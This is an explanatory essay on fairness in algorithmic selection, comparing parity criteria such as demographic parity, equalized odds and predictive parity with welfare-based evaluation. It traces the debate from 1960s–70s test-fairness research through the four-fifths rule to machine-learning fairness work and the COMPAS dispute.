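# Welfare or parity: judging algorithmic selection by its consequences or by counting who is selected

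## What parity counts and what the welfare argument says it misses

Algorithmic selection uses a statistical model to decide who gets something, such as a loan, a job interview, a university place or release on bail. The model takes what an institution knows about a person and returns a score, usually an estimate of how likely that person is to do what the institution wants. The institution sets a cut-off and selects the people who score above it.

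Scores of this kind often favour some groups over others, and researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests to detect when this is unfair. Most are parity criteria, which compare some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, between a protected group (defined by race or sex, for example) and everybody else. If the rates match, the system passes. A rival approach, with roots in welfare economics and moral philosophy, judges a system by how it affects people's lives. Its supporters point out that a bank can lend to equal shares of two groups and still leave one of them much worse off than the other.

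### Four parity criteria

Suppose a lender scores applicants for a loan of fixed size. One hundred people apply from group A and 100 from group B, the protected group. In each group, 40 applicants are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan if they got it. The lender selects 20 people from each group, and 16 of each 20 are qualified.

Three variables describe each applicant. D is 1 if the lender selects the applicant, Y is 1 if the applicant is qualified, and Z is 1 if the applicant belongs to the protected group. Otherwise, each is 0. P(D=1 | Z=1) is the share of protected applicants whom the lender selects, where the bar means "among".

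- Demographic parity holds when the selection rate is the same in both groups: P(D=1 | Z=1) = P(D=1 | Z=0). The lender selects 20 in 100 on each side.
- Equal opportunity holds when the selection rate is the same among the qualified: P(D=1 | Y=1, Z=1) = P(D=1 | Y=1, Z=0). The lender selects 16 of 40 on each side.
- Equalized odds holds when equal opportunity does and the unqualified also have equal selection rates: P(D=1 | Y=0, Z=1) = P(D=1 | Y=0, Z=0). The lender selects 4 of 60 on each side.
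- Predictive parity holds when the people selected in each group include an equal share of qualified people: P(Y=1 | D=1, Z=1) = P(Y=1 | D=1, Z=0). Here it is 16 of 20 on each side.

So this lender passes all four, which is unusual. It can do so because the two groups contain the same share of people who would repay. Where those shares differ, no system can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds unless its predictions are perfect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. The example uses equal shares so that the argument below does not depend on which parity criterion one prefers.

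In practice D and Z are easy to observe and Y is not, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason for comparing selection rates alone. Another is that sometimes one decision is better for the person whatever the value of Y, as with admission to college or release from detention, so the decisions alone show how benefits and harms fall across groups. Calling one decision better regardless of Y is already a fairly strong judgement about welfare.

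### Welfare, and three ways to add it up

Welfare is how well a person's life goes, and "utility" is the number that represents it in a model. Suppose every applicant has a utility of 10 before applying. A loan raises it to 15 in either group. A refusal lowers it by 1 for people in group A, perhaps because most of them can borrow from relatives, and by 3 for people in group B, because they turn to a much more expensive lender.

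A person's baseline welfare is her welfare if the lender rejects her: 9 in group A and 7 in group B. Her selection benefit is the difference between her welfare if the lender selects her and her welfare if it rejects her, so 6 in group A and 8 in group B. The average change in each group is then:

- Group A: (20 × 5 − 80 × 1) / 100 = +0.2
- Group B: (20 × 5 − 80 × 3) / 100 = −1.4

Every parity criterion holds, but group B still ends up 1.6 units per person behind the other group. The whole gap comes from the people the lender turned away, because those who got a loan gained the same 5 units in both groups.

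Ranking lending policies overall requires a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's welfare into a single score. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write the general form as a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is the weight society places on it. Different weights represent different moral positions.

- The sum gives everyone the same weight. Economists call it Benthamite, after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.
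- A priority-weighted sum gives more weight to the worse off. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, use a two-group version: k times the average utility of the worse-off group, plus the average of the better-off group, with k greater than 1.
- The welfare of the worst off, min(u₁, …, uₙ), puts all the weight on whoever has least. Economists name it after the philosopher John Rawls.

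Applied to single persons, the Rawlsian rule has nothing to say about this lender. With 40 loans to give, somebody in group B always goes without and ends at 7. Baumann and colleagues apply it to group averages instead, and then it does discriminate between policies. Here are three ways to divide the 40 loans, with k set at 2 and all figures as changes from the starting point:

| Loans to A and B | Average change, A | Average change, B | Sum of the averages | Priority-weighted sum | Worse-off group |
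|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | +0.20 | −1.40 | −1.20 | −2.60 | −1.40 |
| 8 and 32 | −0.52 | −0.44 | −0.96 | −1.48 | −0.52 |
| 0 and 40 | −1.00 | +0.20 | −0.80 | −1.80 | −1.00 |

All three functions rank the equal split last, but they don't all rank the same alternative first. Maximizing the plain sum means giving every loan to group B, since a loan is worth 8 units there and only 6 in group A. I doubt that many applicants in group A would call that fair.

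Card and Smith conclude in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) that no way of valuing outcomes will satisfy everyone, and that arguing for a particular one is a political act. Someone who judges selection by welfare instead of parity therefore still has to make a moral choice about how to value outcomes.

### The argument, premise by premise

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, give a compact statement of the case against parity before they test parity criteria against a social welfare function. Spelled out, it runs:

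1. Disparities between groups are unjust because the groups benefit unequally from selection.
2. How much a group benefits depends on what selection and rejection do to the people in it.
3. Parity criteria record only how many people the institution selects, in the whole group or among the qualified.
4. So parity can hold while the injustice remains, and fail where there is none.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which Chen and colleagues introduce with the word "presumably". They offer it as the most likely explanation for why people object to disparities, but do not argue for it.

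Examples show that Premise 2 is close to a truism. Mitchell and colleagues compare refusing someone a loan for education with refusing someone else a similar sum for a vacation home. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of targeted advertising, which may tell wealthier people about things they can afford while steering poorer people towards payday loans.

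Readers can check premise 3 against the formulas, which contain only D, Y and Z, but the premise is slightly too strong. Y records whether the borrower would repay, and defaulting is usually bad for the borrower as well as the bank, so a criterion that uses Y carries some information about benefit. It doesn't measure how much repaying, defaulting or going without a loan matters to the person.

Let s be a group's selection rate, c the welfare a person loses if refused, and a the benefit of being selected rather than refused. The average change in the group's welfare is then s × a − c. If a and c are the same in both groups, the gap between their average changes is a times the gap in selection rates, so counting who is selected is enough to compare them. The equal-stakes assumption is that being selected changes welfare by the same amount in every group, and so does being refused. The welfare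 argument against parity applies only where this assumption fails. Finding out whether it fails for, say, mortgages in a given city takes evidence that the four lines above don't provide.

The second half of the conclusion is that parity can also fail where there is no injustice. Suppose the lender finds more money and lends to 40 people in group B while still lending to 20 in group A. Group B's average change is now (40 × 5 − 60 × 3) / 100 = +0.2, the same as group A's. Yet the selection rates are 40% for group B and 20% for group A, so demographic parity fails badly.

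*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates diabetes risk for about 18,000 people in a US health survey. Screening has drawbacks, such as time off work, and earlier research suggests that it typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. That group included 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients, so a doctor who screens exactly the people likely to benefit will violate demographic parity. To achieve parity while screening the same number of people, the doctor would have to screen White patients with a risk as low as about 1%, for whom the expected drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and pass over Asian patients with a risk of up to about 2.5%, who would have benefited.

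The screening example favors critics of parity because testing one patient doesn't leave fewer tests for others. A lender with 40 loans to make, by contrast, can lend to more people in one group only by lending to fewer in the other. The higher risk in some groups may also have unjust causes, even if the screening rule adds nothing to them.

### Three complaints that need different evidence

Critics of parity tend to press several complaints at once, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

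The lender example illustrates the complaint that parity leaves out the size of benefits. Everyone in the example wants the loan, but going without it harms people in group B more. Supporting this complaint in a real case requires comparing amounts of welfare between people, which is difficult.

Another objection is that parity leaves out the possibility of harm. The selection benefit can be negative, as when a borrower defaults and ends up with a lower credit score. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical cancer drug. A patient cured without side effects scores 0, an untreated patient scores −0.4, and a patient who suffers side effects scores −0.8. If p is the chance of avoiding side effects, treatment is worth −0.8 × (1 − p) on average, which is better than −0.4 only when p is above one half. The hospital treats the patients above that threshold. Now suppose that patients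 from a minority suffer side effects more often, so fewer of them qualify. Raising their treatment rate to match the majority's would mean treating people who can expect to be worse off as a result. To see this harm, doctors need to know only whether treatment helps or hurts a given patient, which they can often judge without agreeing on a scale of welfare.

The remaining complaint is that an institution enforcing parity may end up selecting fewer people in both groups. Hu and Chen proved that tightening a parity constraint on a common type of classifier can leave both groups worse off, but they measure a group's utility by the number of its members who receive a favourable decision. Because the harm they describe is a drop in that number, their result doesn't support premise 3. It is an objection to enforcing equality regardless of the harm it does, and it would stand even if every loan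 were worth the same to everyone. Baumann and colleagues likewise list this "leveling down" problem separately from the complaint that parity compares decisions and not their consequences. The diabetes case is different because equalising the rates there keeps the total number of screenings about the same but gives some of them to the wrong people.

### Where the replies strike

Some defenders of parity reject premise 1 because they think a disparity can be unfair for reasons unrelated to who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such views. Brian Hedden argues that a risk score must mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to, and Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that a decision-maker must care equally about each group.

 

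A critic of parity can fall back on the weaker claim that unequal benefit is one source of injustice among others. That claim still supports the conclusion that an injustice can remain when parity holds, but it no longer supports the conclusion that a gap in selection rates is fair whenever the groups benefit equally, because the gap might be unfair on Hedden's grounds or someone else's.

The usual reply to premise 2 is that nobody can apply it; hardly anyone denies it outright. Card and Smith, who are themselves critical of parity criteria, doubt that anyone can measure well-being well enough to compare people fairly, and Baumann and colleagues concede that utility functions are hard to define in practice. The 5, the 1 and the 3 in the lender example are assumed, and a real lender has only counts, not figures like these.

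One reply to premise 3 is that parity criteria do measure welfare under particular assumptions. Baumann and colleagues prove that demographic parity is equivalent to equal average utility when selection has one fixed value for everyone and rejection has another. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) expresses demographic parity as a social welfare function by assigning each person a utility of 1 if selected and 0 if not, then scoring a policy as 1 minus the gap between the two groups' averages. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) similarly derives demographic parity and equalized odds from a more general welfare-style criterion. The mathematics is sound, but it makes explicit that the reply depends on the equal-stakes assumption, which the critics dispute.

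Someone could also accept all three premises but deny that the conclusion is much of an objection, because parity was only ever meant as evidence. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues this about a related measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. A difference in that ratio gives reason to suspect unfairness but does not constitute it. Barocas and colleagues treat the rate at which a system wrongly marks people as undeserving as a proxy for the burden on their group, and as a starting point for asking whether the system perpetuates inequality. A proxy can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. How often parity is wrong depends on how much the stakes of selection differ between groups, which we cannot learn from examples about invented lenders.

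## 1966 to 1981: research on fair testing turns from ratios to utilities

Psychologists in the United States wrote down most of today's parity criteria between 1966 and 1976, for the tests that employers and colleges used to choose people. By the end of that decade, some of them had decided that matching ratios was a mistake. They wanted employers and colleges to put a value on each possible result of a selection and aim for the highest expected total value.

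The research began with the legal question of whether an ability test broke the Civil Rights Act of 1964 if one group scored lower on it than another. Title VI of the act barred institutions that received federal money, including universities, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Title VII barred employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex.

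*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) describes how quickly tests came under suspicion. In 1964 an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test took no account of the disadvantages he had grown up with. The state's supreme court found that Myart had actually passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests. Defenders of testing worried that the alternatives, such as interviews, would be even more subjective.

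### Equal predictions

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. A college can fit a regression line to predict students' grades from their test scores. Under Cleary's definition, the test is biased for a group if a line fitted to all students consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for that group. She thought the word "unfair" was especially apt when the predictions were too low. She compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges, identifying Black students from admissions records, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

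Cleary's definition implies that selectors should fit a separate line for each group if the lines differ, then take the applicants with the highest predicted grades. In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied hiring, similarly wrote that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of getting it. In 1971 Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned this into the equal risk model, in which the employer picks a minimum chance of success, say 70%, and sets each group's cut-off at the score where an applicant has that chance.

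Both models are related to the modern requirement that a score mean the same thing in every group. Hutchinson and Mitchell call this requirement sufficiency, and predictive parity is a weaker form of it for yes-or-no decisions.

Both models suit the institution, but Cole showed in *Bias in Selection* that they can harm applicants. When a test predicts poorly in one group, a high score there is weaker evidence of success, so the models raise that group's cut-off, and its members can lose places because of a defect in the test. In one of her invented cases, 15.9% of the minority applicants would have succeeded, but both models selected none of them.

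### Equal ratios

Other models of the early 1970s compared counts. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a college, and 60 of those in group A and 40 of those in group B are qualified, meaning they would pass the course. The college has 50 places and fills them like this:

| | Group A: selected | Group A: rejected | Group B: selected | Group B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 24 | 36 | 14 | 26 |
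| Unqualified | 6 | 34 | 6 | 54 |

Under Robert Thorndike's constant ratio model (1971), a college should select from each group in proportion to the number of qualified people in it. A college that selects 30 people from group A, where 60 are qualified, and 20 from group B, where 40 are, passes because the ratio of selected to qualified people is 0.5 in both groups. The model does not require the people selected to be the qualified ones. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no common modern name for the ratio.

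The conditional probability model is the same as equal opportunity. Among qualified applicants, the college selects 24 of 60 (40%) from one group and 14 of 40 (35%) from the other, so it fails this test. Cole called it the equal opportunity model four decades before machine-learning researchers arrived at it in 2016. Richard Darlington had written down a closely related condition in 1971, using correlations between group membership, test score and later performance. He also briefly listed the condition that test scores be uncorrelated with group membership, which is roughly demographic parity.

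The equal probability model is now called predictive parity. The selection fails this test too, because 80% of those selected from group A are qualified, compared with 70% from group B. Robert Linn described the model in 1973 without recommending it. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, credits it to Einhorn and Bass, but their model fixes the chance of success at the cut-off, while this one uses the average across everyone selected.

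The share of qualified people who are selected equals the number selected per qualified person times the share of those selected who are qualified. That is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in group A and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in group B. A college that satisfies two of the models therefore also satisfies the third.

The choice of model can greatly change the share of minority applicants selected. Cole imagined 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places, with one regression line that fits both groups. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed. The regression and equal risk models each select 4.5% of the minority applicants, Thorndike's selects 13.3% and Cole's own selects 16.4%. Moving from equal risk to equal opportunity lowered the success rate of the people selected only modestly, from 88% to 81% in the worst of her five cases.

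Lewis used simulation to try to choose among the three ratio models, for the Federal Aviation Administration, which trained air traffic controllers on a pass-or-fail course. She repeatedly drew a "majority" of 900 and a "minority" of 100 from the same artificial population, so any gap between them was due to chance. Thorndike's ratio in the small group ranged from 13% below the large group's to 14% above it. This noise affected all three models about equally, and she concluded that the choice among them had to remain subjective.

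### The same rule applied to the people turned away

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fair selection. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that the ratio models conflict with their own converses. If it is fair to select people in proportion to the number qualified, they reasoned, it should be just as fair to reject people in proportion to the number unqualified, yet the two rules can lead to different selections.

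The college above has 50 places and 100 qualified applicants, so under Thorndike's model it selects half as many people as are qualified in each group, which means 30 from A and 20 from B. It must also reject 150 people, and 100 applicants are unqualified, so under the converse it rejects 1.5 times as many people as are unqualified in each group. That means 60 rejections in group A and 90 in group B, which leaves 40 places for A and 10 for B. Group B therefore gets either 20 places or 10 under what seems to be the same principle, with the same applicants and the same number of places.

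Thorndike's model and its converse can both be satisfied only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the college selects exactly as many people from each group as are qualified. Let q be the qualified share of a group and s its selection rate, and write v for s/q and w for (1 − s)/(1 − q). Thorndike's model requires v to be equal across groups, and the converse requires w to be equal. Since s and 1 − s add up to 1, qv + (1 − q)w = 1 in each group. If q differs between the groups, the same v and w can satisfy that equation in both only when v and w are both 1, which means that s = q in each group.

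Petersen and Novick raised the same objection to the other ratio models, where it is weaker. Cole's model and its converse, that unqualified people should have the same chance of rejection in each group, together make equalized odds. Petersen and Novick thought that this pair, too, required equal shares of qualified people in each group, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake. For example, a college could select 24 of the 60 qualified and 6 of the 40 unqualified applicants in group A, and 16 of the 40 qualified and 9 of the 60 unqualified in group B. In both groups, qualified applicants would have a 40% chance of selection and unqualified applicants a 15% chance. In practice, though, a college with one test and one cut-off per group can rarely meet both conditions, because the cut-off that gives the right selection rate for qualified applicants also fixes the rate for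 unqualified ones.

Su (1976), in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, reports another of their objections. Thorndike's and Cole's models give the majority the lower cut-off when the minority is Japanese or Chinese American and the majority is White. This is a problem for anyone who adopted the models to help minorities, but not necessarily for Cole, whose stated aim was an equal chance for qualified people in any group.

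### A value for each of four outcomes

Petersen and Novick proposed instead treating fair selection as a problem of maximizing expected utility. In *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, Petersen (1976) traces the basic model to a 1975 article by Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su and to her own 1974 work. Su's dissertation, which Gross supervised, sets out the model in full.

Each applicant is qualified or unqualified, and the institution selects or rejects her, so there are four possible outcomes. The institution gives each outcome a utility, which may differ between groups. It then looks for the cut-offs that maximize expected utility.

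Take one group and suppose, for now, that places are unlimited. Let p be the chance that an applicant with a given score is qualified.

- Selecting her has expected utility p × u(qualified, selected) + (1 − p) × u(unqualified, selected).
- Rejecting her has expected utility p × u(qualified, rejected) + (1 − p) × u(unqualified, rejected).

Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified, G what the institution gains by selecting a qualified applicant instead of rejecting her, and L what it loses by selecting an unqualified applicant instead of rejecting her. Selecting an applicant is at least as good as rejecting her when pG ≥ (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p ≥ L / (L + G).

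Suppose the college values selecting a qualified person at +1, selecting an unqualified person at −1, and any rejection at 0. G and L are both 1, so it selects anyone with at least an even chance of being qualified. If it then values rejecting a qualified member of group B at −1 instead of 0, G rises to 2 for that group, and the required chance falls to one in three.

The college still needs a cut-off on the test. Su assumes that test scores and later performance follow a joint normal distribution in each group, and measures both in standard deviations from the group's own average. If r is the correlation between the two and m is the pass mark, the cut-off is

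x = (m + z√(1 − r²)) / r

where z is the point on the normal curve with a share L / (L + G) of the area below it. Give group B the figures of Cole's invented minority, with r = 0.5 and m = 0.5. When the required chance is one half, z is 0 and the cut-off is 1.0, which about 16% of the group reach. At one third, z is −0.43, the cut-off drops to (0.5 − 0.37) / 0.5, or about 0.25, and 40% of the group reach it.

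With a fixed number of places, the last person selected from each group must add the same utility, so pG − (1 − p)L must be equal at the two cut-offs. Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues later restated this condition in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection*, using a logistic curve for p. In the example, the added utility is 2p − 1 for group A and 3p − 1 for group B. If competition raises the required chance to 75% in group A, it will be 50% in group B.

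When the utilities are the same for both groups, the condition becomes equal p at the two cut-offs, which is the equal risk model. Su used this connection to work out what values the other models imply. In the case with 100 places, Cole's cut-offs admit minority applicants with a chance of success as low as 50% and reject majority applicants with a chance of up to 68%. A college with the +1 and −1 above would do that only if it assigned a utility of about −0.75 to turning away a qualified minority applicant and zero to turning away a qualified majority applicant. Nobody chose the figure of −0.75, and in another of Cole's cases, where his model and the equal risk model give identical cut-offs, the implied figure is zero. Su objected that the values implicit in the ratio models shift with the accuracy of the test and the averages of the groups, and can end up contrary to what the institution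 wants.

### From pass or fail to degrees of success

With four outcomes, a student who barely passes counts the same as the best student of the year. Cole had already noted this limitation in her own model, Thorndike's and the equal risk model. In 1981 the Dutch psychometricians Gideon Mellenbergh and Wim van der Linden published a version in which utility rises in a straight line with later performance.

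Let y be the grade an applicant would earn and d the pass mark. Selecting her is worth a₁ + b₁(y − d), and rejecting her is worth a₀ + b₀(d − y), where b₁ and b₀ are positive and all four constants can vary by group. Both values are linear in y, so the college can compare them using only her predicted grade. It should select her if that grade is at least d + (a₀ − a₁) / (b₀ + b₁).

If a₁ and a₀ are equal, the college selects everyone whose predicted grade reaches the pass mark. Raising a₁ for one group lowers the predicted grade its members need. Darlington had made a similar proposal in 1971, that an institution decide openly how many points of later performance it would give up to select a member of a particular group.

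The two versions can lead to different decisions about the same person. Suppose the pass mark is 2.0 and two applicants both have a predicted grade of 2.3, with a standard error of 0.3 for one and 0.9 for the other. Their chances of passing are 84% and 63%. A college that requires a 70% chance will reject the second applicant, while the linear version treats the two alike. Treating them alike removes part of Cole's complaint about groups for whom a test predicts poorly, though an unreliable test will still give fewer of their members a high predicted grade.

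### Whose utility?

A utility in this literature is usually the decision-maker's. Su defines it as a measure of how much the decision-maker, such as the institution, prefers an outcome. She would have the decision-maker consider, among other things, the cost of the programme, the benefit to the institution, and what a successful person could contribute to the institution or to her own group. The last of these brings in benefits to society, and Petersen and Novick's side of the debate described reducing disadvantage as having high social utility. People who accept the utilities will call the resulting selection fair, but Su expected the minority, the majority and the institution to disagree about them, and concluded that no universal procedure for fair selection could exist.

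She did see that applicants would fill in the table differently. For the institution, selecting someone who fails may be worse than rejecting someone who would have succeeded, while for the applicant the reverse may be true. Suppose an applicant values a place at +5 if she passes and −2 if she fails, and a rejection at −1 either way. Then G is 6, L is 1, and she is better off with a place whenever her chance of passing is above one in seven. The college in the example requires an even chance, so by its own values it is right to refuse applicants whose chances fall between one in seven and one in two, even though they would gain from a place.

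The welfare argument concerns that second set of numbers, which the expected-utility model allows but does not require. Su thought a committee of faculty and students should set a college's utilities, and a committee of personnel staff and managers should set a company's. Neither committee would include rejected applicants. Baumann and colleagues later kept the four outcomes but measured each outcome's utility to the person the decision is about. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports that selection rates and the other familiar parity measures are averages of that person's utility over the four outcomes, when the four utilities are set to particular values.

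Changing who sets the utilities doesn't make them easier to determine. Su warned that decision-makers asked to rate outcomes repeatedly would probably contradict themselves. Chen and Novick, in *On the Use of a Cumulative Distribution as a Utility Function*, still held that decision theory is useful only if utilities can be quantified, and they offered a way to fit smooth curves to them.

### Hunter and Schmidt, and the end of the debate

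John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, also writing in 1976, doubted that statistics could define fair selection. They described three ethical positions that cannot be reconciled. The first is to select whoever has the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, even race. The second is to do the same without using race. The third is to give each group a share of the places. They then examined the statistical definitions and found technical or social faults in every one. According to Lewis, they conceded that they could not agree on a definition themselves.

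They also objected to the causal reasoning behind some of the models. Darlington had justified one of his conditions by saying that ability affects test scores. But colleges record a grade average from years after the test, which cannot have caused the test score and at best stands in for ability. Gross and Su's model has the same problem, because its four outcomes depend on that record of who succeeded.

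*Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* argues that comparing a test with a biased record can make a fair test look unfair. This was one reason to study individual test questions instead, asking whether people of equal ability from different groups are equally likely to answer correctly. Test designers could do this using only the answers, and still do so today.

Hutchinson and Mitchell say that research on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have halted right after the 1976 issue, which they attribute to the number of competing definitions and the lack of any clear way to choose between them. The search for the right ratio did end, but Mellenbergh, van der Linden, Chen and Novick were still refining utility models in 1981. Looking back in 2001, Cole called the results of the fairness research disappointing and added that the profession and the public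 often disagreed about what was fair.

Practice did not follow the research. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group. This method makes selection rates equal across groups when an employer applies the same percentile cut-off to everyone. Congress banned it in 1991.

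## 1978 to 2017: parity rules in law and machine learning, and the reasons for counting

In 1978, while psychologists were turning from ratios to utilities, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against employers. The Guidelines rest on a ratio of selection rates that a personnel office can calculate on paper. Three decades later, machine-learning researchers began building similar comparisons into software.

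### The four-fifths rule

To apply the rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a companion to the Guidelines, gives the example of an employer who hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the White rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indians is below four-fifths.

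The agencies called this a rule of thumb and were willing to depart from it in either direction. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black hiring rate is 15% and the White rate is 20%, a ratio of 0.75. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant instead of a White one, the Black rate would have been higher. With numbers that small, the agencies would not assume an adverse impact unless the pattern continued.

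The agencies' other example is an employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record, which they suppose would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies said they would treat that as adverse impact. Petersen and Novick had found the same weakness in the ratio models of the 1970s, which could give different results depending on whether they were applied to the people selected or the people rejected.

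An employer who fails the rule has not necessarily broken the law. According to the agencies, a low ratio supports only an "initial inference" and a request for more information. It can become the start of a disparate-impact claim, which alleges that a practice disproportionately excludes a group, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where a company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of them significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the claim into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, describes three steps:

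1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Passing the rule doesn't settle the matter either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion and 80% of White candidates passed a written exam. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that Black candidates who had failed the exam could still challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals, and the promotion of other Black candidates did not help them.

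None of the three steps deals with how much applicants gain from a job or lose by being refused one. Business necessity concerns the employer's needs, so a company can win by showing that its test predicts good work, even if the group it mostly rejects has far fewer other jobs to turn to. Disparate-impact law is about consequences in that plaintiffs don't have to prove intent, but the consequences it covers are mostly counts of who is selected.

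### From a rule of thumb to a constraint

Software that selects people usually works by optimization. A lender, for example, looks for the model that minimizes its expected losses. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) added a fairness condition, that the model must treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure how different two applicants, x and y, are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their chances of selection may then differ by at most d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of getting a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

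They also considered demographic parity and found it too weak by itself, because a hostile firm could satisfy it by deliberately choosing unqualified people from the protected group, then use their failures to justify rejecting the group later. But their own condition requires a measure of how similar any two applicants are, which is about as hard to supply as a measure of welfare. They suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

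Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, avoided that problem by going back to group rates. They defined equal opportunity and equalized odds for machine learning, and showed how to achieve them without retraining a model. A lender keeps the scores and sets a cut-off for each group, randomizing some decisions if equalized odds requires it. The method needs only each past applicant's group, score and repayment record.

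"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (2016) compares lending policies using about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. The lender makes money on a loan only if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of repaying, so the most profitable policy sets a separate cut-off for each racial group at the score that corresponds to 82%. A single cut-off for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures cover only the lender's profit and leave out what borrowers gained from extra loans or lost by defaulting on them.

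### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over competing parity criteria began in May 2016, when Angwin, Larson and colleagues published *Machine Bias* at the news organisation ProPublica. They examined COMPAS, a score the company Northpointe sold to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. They compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with police records for the following two years.

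Here, a defendant is selected if he is labelled low-risk, which helps him get released, and qualified if he does not reoffend. COMPAS fell far short of equal opportunity, because among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45% of the Black ones as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the White ones.

Northpointe's researchers responded that summer with a different comparison, the reoffending rates of defendants labelled medium or high risk. These were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so the label meant roughly the same thing in both groups. This is predictive parity applied to the people rejected instead of the people selected.

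Both sides had their figures right. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, as measured by new arrests, and a gap like that forces at least one of the comparisons to come out unequal. To see why, let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the selection rate among its qualified members, f the selection rate among its unqualified members, and v the qualified share of the people selected. Selected people are either qualified, which accounts for qt of the group, or unqualified, which accounts for (1 − q)f. So v = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f), and rearranging gives:

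f = t × q/(1 − q) × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same in two groups but q differs, f has to differ too. Suppose a court assesses 100 people from each group and releases three-quarters of those who would not reoffend. It also achieves predictive parity, with three-quarters of the people released in each group not reoffending:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 40 |
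| Would reoffend | 40 | 60 |
| Released, would not reoffend | 45 | 30 |
| Released, would reoffend | 15 | 10 |
| Release rate among those who would reoffend | 37.5% | 16.7% |

The court could equalize the last row at 25% by releasing 10 people who would reoffend from group A and 15 from group B. But 82% of the people released from group A would then not reoffend, compared with 67% from group B, which violates predictive parity. A yes-or-no decision can avoid this conflict only by releasing nobody who would reoffend, which makes v equal to 1 and f equal to 0, or by releasing none of the people who would not reoffend.

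*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived a version of this equation in studying the COMPAS dispute. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores with many levels. It required that a given score correspond to the same chance of reoffending in each group, and that the groups have equal average scores both among people who reoffend and among those who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

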